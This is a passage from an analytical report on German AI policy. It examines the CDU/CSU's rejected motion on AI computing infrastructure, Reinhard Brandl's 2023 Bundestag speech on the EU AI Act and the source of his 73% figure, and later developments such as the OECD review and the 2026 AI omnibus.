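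Wolfgang Nagel, of the Technical University of Dresden, disagreed with Hollas about the cloud, because he thought science needed public supercomputers, and with Bienert about size, because he did not believe in a single AI machine for 450 million euros. He predicted that within five years most developers would further train large open models with specialist knowledge, for which medium-sized machines would be enough. Ute Schmid, of the University of Bamberg, took the position closest to the motion's. She called public computing infrastructure that start-ups, companies and universities could share "very sensible", but recommended a European approach because the American companies were spending so much.

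Nicole Büttner-Thiel, of the German Startups Association, knew of no start-up using the public supercomputers, but said her information might be out of date. Bienert said that start-ups were more or less forced to use American cloud services. He had also wanted vouchers to help them pay for computing time, but the government had dropped these during the budget cuts. Büttner-Thiel considered computing infrastructure important but expected the quickest gains from specialised applications, for instance in medical technology and manufacturing.

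Katharina Morik, a retired professor at the Technical University of Dortmund, was surprised that the group had forgotten its own success. Karliczek's strategy had created the AI competence centres, and Morik wanted the government to build on them. She was mainly concerned that young researchers were leaving for the United States because German universities gave them only temporary contracts. Schmid also judged the ministry's AI programmes since 2018 positively.

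The demands for neuromorphic chips and quantum computers did worst. Hollas said that both technologies were still at the research stage, that nobody knew whether quantum computers would help AI at all, and that politicians should leave the choice to scientists. Jarzombek spoke of gross misinformation and said that a commercial market for quantum computing already existed, which does not show whether the machines are useful for AI.

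Several of these experts had something to gain. Bienert and Büttner-Thiel spoke for companies that wanted public support, Kersting said he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, and Nagel was a director of one of the competence centres. Still, the evidence on access is fairly strong, because nobody at the hearing named a start-up training its models on the Gauss machines. The dispute about where to put new hardware was smaller than it sounded, because Bienert mentioned placing a dedicated AI computer next to JUPITER at Jülich, which would also have fitted the group's demand for separate resources at an existing centre. It was still unclear who would pay for it.

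### The rejection

On 12 June 2024, the Research Committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. According to the Bundestag's report, the SPD, Greens, FDP, Left Party and BSW (a new party that had split from the Left) voted against the motion, only the CDU/CSU voted for it, and the AfD abstained. Five other committees also recommended rejecting it that day, including the Digital Committee, where Brandl was a member. The AfD voted against the motion in the Digital Committee.

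The parties gave these reasons in the Research Committee:

| Party | Main objections |
|---|---|
| SPD | The government was already acting; smaller computing centres mattered too; the administration should finish going digital before using AI widely; the group had not said how it would pay |
| Greens | Few new ideas; no European perspective |
| FDP | Nothing new; Germany also needed private capital and skilled immigrants |
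| AfD | The state should not be an anchor customer; funding unclear; nothing on digital sovereignty |
| BSW | Nothing on workers or on military uses of AI |

The AfD's objection about technological sovereignty was wrong, since the group had written a whole passage on the subject. The Greens' objection about Europe was stronger, because the group discussed Europe at length in its introduction but addressed nearly all its demands to German institutions.

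The coalition's most common argument, that the government was already doing what the group wanted, was only partly true. The ministry had started to open its supercomputers, but the people who were supposed to benefit had noticed little of it. Bienert also said he could not yet see the state acting as an anchor customer for AI models. The group claimed that the hearing had confirmed its proposals. The hearing did confirm the need for more computing power and faster procedures, but several experts wanted a different solution from the one in the motion.

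The full chamber still had to vote on the committee's recommendation.

The problems remained after the motion. In 2026, with the CDU and CSU back in government, a paper before the Bundestag again called for better access to computing power, faster funding procedures and coordination between ministries. It also described many AI start-ups as short of money.

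## Was Germany losing ground to the United States and China, and was regulation to blame?

Germany was far behind the United States and China in building large AI models when Brandl spoke on 13 October 2023. The AI Act can explain little of that gap, because the American lead went back to at least 2017 and the EU was still negotiating the law. Brandl had better evidence for a narrower claim, that companies could not tell what they would have to do under the new rules.

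### Brandl's argument

The Bundestag debated the AI Act for about 70 minutes that Friday, and Brandl was the last speaker for the CDU/CSU group. According to the Bundestag transcript, he began by describing the interns in his office. A year earlier they had mainly used Google, and now they typed his assignments word for word into ChatGPT. He had decided to praise them for it, because he expected that within a few years every job advertisement would require such tools, just as they now required Word or Excel.

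He then argued in four steps:

1. Of all large AI language models, 73% came from the United States, 15% from China and 12% from the rest of the world, including Europe.
2. Politicians could ask how to regulate the little that happened in Europe as perfectly as possible. They should really be asking how to make more happen there.
3. Regulation could help, but not the regulation under negotiation in Brussels. German AI companies did not know whether it would apply to them, how much work the conformity checks would take or what they risked if they missed a requirement.
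4. The result now depended on the German government's position in the trilogue, the closing negotiation between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The group had wanted to hear that position in the debate and had heard "nothing".

Brandl blamed the division of responsibilities. He said Wissing's newspaper interviews suggested quite sensible views, but Wissing had no say, and Buschmann and Habeck, who did, kept quiet. Habeck was in the chamber, and Brandl asked him for a formal government statement to parliament (*Regierungserklärung*) on how Germany would deal with this industrial revolution.

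He also quoted the company Aleph Alpha, whose founder, Jonas Andrulis, the group had invited to a hearing in May. Aleph Alpha wrote that uncertainty about the rules was making many firms hold back on innovation, and that starting companies and investing were becoming less attractive. Shortly before, Franziska Brantner (Greens), parliamentary state secretary at the economy ministry, had praised the company as proof of Germany's strength. Brandl concluded that "we" were losing ground month by month, and that no large language model developed in Europe had a substantial share of the world market.

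Brandl warned of lost ground and legal uncertainty. He at most implied a danger of dependence on foreign suppliers, although the group warned of it openly in its motion. He did not discuss harm from AI systems, either here or in his speech of 28 September. Other speakers did, including Tabea Rößner (Greens), who chaired the Digital Committee. She cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the use of AI led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families. Jarzombek complained that only "dystopians" were speaking.

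### What the group wanted from the AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, for example in recruitment. The group set out its wishes in CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a motion of 4 July. It called on the government to give the trilogue the highest priority and to agree at once on a single position that favoured innovation. In the negotiations, the government was to push for:

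- a definition of AI centred on machine learning, so that the law would not cover conventional software;
- wider exceptions for research, development and testing;
- documentation duties for foundation models only where the developer was very large, and no separate copyright duties;
- the removal of two additions by the European Parliament, a mandatory fundamental-rights assessment and the environment as a criterion for "high risk";
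- the same interpretation in every member state, without large new authorities in Brussels;
- relief for start-ups, and support for AI at the existing supercomputing centres or through LEAM.

The group welcomed parts of the Parliament's text, especially the move towards different rules for different sectors. It accepted strict duties for systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and did not want to scrap the law.

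Brantner said the group opposed a strong European authority but also did not want national authorities to interpret the law differently. She overstated this slightly, since the group had objected to "large" authorities with sprawling structures. But she had found a weak point in the motion, because the group did not explain who would make sure 27 countries applied the law in the same way.

### How the coalition replied

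Brandl was wrong to say he had heard nothing about the government's position. Michael Theurer (FDP), parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, and Brantner had both described it before he spoke. The government wanted to regulate applications according to their risk and let developers of foundation models regulate themselves, though Brantner specified that this self-regulation would be "binding". On this point the government was arguably more lenient than the CDU/CSU parliamentary group, which wanted legal duties for the largest developers.

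The complaint about secrecy had some basis, however. Petra Sitte (Left Party) also said that the government's answers to written questions left its negotiating position unclear. MPs even argued about who was negotiating. When Funke-Kaiser called out that it was obviously the digital ministry, Ronja Kemmer (CDU) replied that the economy ministry saw this differently. The group itself had written in its motion that Wissing's ministry was supposed to conduct the talks in Brussels, although it had no formal lead. If so, Wissing had more influence than Brandl acknowledged.

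Funke-Kaiser interrupted Brandl to ask whether he had spoken to "your Commission President" Ursula von der Leyen (CDU), who was responsible for the draft. Brandl avoided the question by answering that the group was in close contact with its colleagues in the European Parliament. The question was fair, because von der Leyen's Commission had proposed the law in spring 2021, when Merkel was still chancellor. But the foundation model rules that the group wanted to soften came from the Parliament, which added them after the release of ChatGPT.

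Rößner then called out that the Union's own people had voted for the Parliament's version. Brandl did not deny it, but said they thought "just as we do" and had to make compromises. This is a reasonable defence, since a party can accept a compromise and still try to improve it in the next round, but his criticism of the law is less convincing because his political allies had helped to write it. Armand Zorn (SPD) claimed that the motion contained no proposal on generative AI. This was incorrect, as one of its items consists of four demands on foundation models.

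Just before Brandl spoke, Holger Becker (SPD) had argued that the motion hardly differed from the coalition's policy, citing the uniform interpretation of the law, the careful classification of educational software and the role of start-ups in setting technical standards. He said the group could not agree with the government on so much and also accuse it of leaving Germany on the sidelines. Theurer even said that points from the motion were guiding the government. Becker was right about these examples, but Rößner had attacked the group's demands on fundamental rights and the environment. Nadine Schön (CDU) reasonably asked which of them spoke for the coalition.

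Tobias Bacherle (Greens) replied last, saying that the Council had settled its position the year before and that anyone could read Germany's additional wishes in an attached statement. The Council had indeed decided on 6 December 2022. But a Council position is where the trilogue starts, and Theurer had just promised that Germany would use the trilogue to push for self-regulation, so the outcome could still be influenced. Brandl's group had also tabled an earlier motion on the AI Act in September 2022, before the Council's decision.

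### Where the 73 percent comes from

Brandl gave no source for his figures, but the group cited one in a footnote to its motion. They come from KI Bundesverband's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023), the feasibility study for the LEAM project. Habeck's economy ministry had commissioned the study. The KI Bundesverband and its partners picked out the foundation models from an existing dataset of AI models and added recent releases, which gave them 125 models published since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Of these, 73% were American and 15% Chinese, or roughly 91 and 19 models. The 12% for everyone else is the remainder, about 15 models.

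The figures changed a little as people repeated them. Brandl spoke of language models, although foundation models can also work with images and other data. In its press release on the study, the KI Bundesverband (2023) rounded the American share up to 75%. Funke-Kaiser attributed the rest of the world's 12% to Europe and called it a market share. The research organisation Fraunhofer (2023), whose institute IAIS worked on the study, put Europe's share at under 2%, or at most two of the 125 models. The KI Bundesverband names three European models (Luminous from Aleph Alpha, the Swedish GPT-SW3 and BLOOM), so the exact share probably depends on how one counts international projects such as BLOOM, which more than 250 institutions worked on.

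A count like this measures how many models a country's developers have published, not how good the models are, how many people use them or how much money they earn, so a small copy counts as much as GPT-3. The count probably understates the American and Chinese lead. According to the KI Bundesverband, all the groundbreaking models came from these two countries, while most models from elsewhere were copies of the GPT design with small changes. The better European ones appeared 15 to 24 months after GPT-3.

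The count also doesn't show whether the gap was growing "month by month", since it gives one total for the whole period. The government's independent commission of experts on research and innovation, EFI (2024), provided better evidence in February 2024. It compared scientific publications and patents and found that China and the United States dominated AI technology while Germany and the EU were falling behind. Becker's claim in the debate that Germany ranked third in AI research can also be true, because a country can hold third place while falling further behind the first two.

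Theurer replied that the coalition had inherited Germany's lag in AI investment from a government led by the CDU and CSU. In 2021, he said, private investors had put 2.35 billion dollars into AI in Germany, compared with 4.4 billion in Britain, 13.4 billion in China and 47.4 billion in the United States. The count of models also largely reflects that government's record, since Merkel governed for almost five of the six years it covers. Funke-Kaiser added that neither the AI strategy of 2018 nor its update in 2020 had mentioned generative AI, although OpenAI had presented GPT-1 and GPT-3 in those years. Kemmer responded by asking where the FDP's own motions on the subject had been.

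### Were the rules holding companies back?

The AI Act was not yet law in 2023, so it could only have affected companies through their expectations. Brandl's argument about uncertainty concerned these expectations, and two experts had supported it at the Digital Committee's hearing on 24 May. In the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), Andrulis described drafts that kept changing and terms that were deliberately vague. He said this was making his customers and competitors cautious, and that AI firms were spending creative energy on compliance. He also said that a maker of foundation models could neither foresee nor control what customers did with them, and compared the draft to a law that would hold computer manufacturers responsible for nasty letters written on their machines.

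Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, said the costs could hit small firms hardest because part of the cost of compliance is fixed, and a small company cannot carry it as Google and Microsoft easily can. He feared that the law would tailor the market to those two companies. But he also wanted minimum standards for all foundation models, for instance on the quality of training data, with most other duties falling on risky applications. Brandl quoted only Aleph Alpha's complaint, but Andrulis also said the industry wanted to take responsibility for its technology and agreed that transparency mattered. In another statement, the company announced its "clear ambition" to implement the AI Act in an exemplary manner.

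The LEAM study points to other causes of the gap. The KI Bundesverband said that building large models requires expertise, computing infrastructure and data, and it considered infrastructure the current bottleneck. The association was also campaigning for a new computing centre, so this conclusion suited it. Industry had built 86% of the 125 models, mostly at companies that could pay for huge computers. Aleph Alpha had raised 28 million euros by then and employed about 50 experts.

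The association also asked AI companies that did not use foundation models what would have to change. About 58% named lower costs, and the same share named open-source models and available data. Computing infrastructure followed with 38% and data protection law with 33%. These percentages are uncertain, because only 71 companies took part in the survey and apparently only about 24 answered this question. Still, regulation was an obstacle for some. Large companies said in interviews that they often could not adapt American models because they would have had to send sensitive data out of Europe. But the obstacle was existing data protection law, which affected their use of AI more than the development of new models.

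### The OECD's findings

In 2024, the OECD published the review of German AI that the government had been waiting for. It had collected its data between November 2022 and October 2023, so the review describes the situation Brandl was talking about. The OECD found that Germany had excellent research and computing capacity that most other European countries lacked. But German companies were slow to adopt AI, especially in manufacturing. Start-ups struggled to find venture capital to grow, and some might move abroad.

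The OECD criticised Germany's cautious interpretation of data protection law, which made data harder to use. It did not list the AI Act among the country's weaknesses and saw a chance for Germany to lead in setting standards for trustworthy AI. Like the opposition, it saw a lack of coordination. Different bodies ran the strategies for AI, data and digital infrastructure, and none had the authority to coordinate the others, so the OECD recommended a commitment from the chancellery. It also advised the government to reserve some public computing capacity for start-ups and smaller firms, and to make it easier for AI start-ups to sell to the state.

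Germany Trade & Invest, the federal agency that promotes Germany as a business location, published *OECD Deems Germany “Global Leader” in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), although the OECD had used those words only about AI research. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a paper for the 2025 election, instead stressed "considerable deficits" in funding, computing infrastructure, skilled workers and data. The OECD praised Germany's computing capacity but said its accessibility still needed to be assessed, and Bitkom reported that companies rarely used the public machines. The OECD presented its review to Brandl's committee in November 2024 (OECD, *Hearing*, 2024).

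### Aleph Alpha, Mistral and the delayed rules

Less than four weeks after Brandl quoted Aleph Alpha's warning about investment, the company announced that it had raised more than 500 million dollars (Aleph Alpha, 2023). Legal uncertainty had evidently not deterred its investors, although a well-known company can raise money more easily than an unknown start-up.

The money did not turn Aleph Alpha into a German OpenAI. The AfD motion *Deutschland in die KI-Zukunft bringen* (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2026) says the company no longer competes to build the leading language model and now concentrates on specialised models for a "sovereign" Europe. Although the motion attacks the government, it does not blame the AI Act for the company's change of course. It calls the lead of the big American and Chinese companies in language models undisputed. Brandl's statement about the world market has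 therefore held up better than Brantner's confidence in Aleph Alpha.

The French company Mistral has continued to build large general models. The Next Web reported that Mistral released Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (internal numbers), for anyone to download in late October 2026. The release shows that a European company can build models of this size under the AI Act, but not that Mistral has a substantial share of the world market.

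Since 2025, Brandl's side has been able to make his argument from government. In his Bundestag speech *zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, Wildberger (2026) told of a founder from Munich whose first customer was an American company because the legal framework was simpler in the United States. He warned that others would set the standards if Germany regulated away every risk in advance. But he also called safety "our moat", a competitive advantage in fields such as health care. The bill he was introducing named the German authorities that would enforce the AI Act. It relied on existing authorities, coordinated by the Federal Network Agency, and avoided a new "super-authority" for AI. This resembles what the group had wanted at European level in 2023.

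Wildberger said the government was also pushing for changes to the AI Act through the "AI omnibus", a package of EU amendments. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to The National Law Review, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This moved the EU in the direction Brandl had wanted. These duties, which the group had tried hardest to narrow, have not yet applied to anyone, so they cannot have directly caused Germany's lag, although companies may have held back in anticipation of them. The Bundestag debated AI regulation on 25 September 2026 at the Greens' request (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026)).
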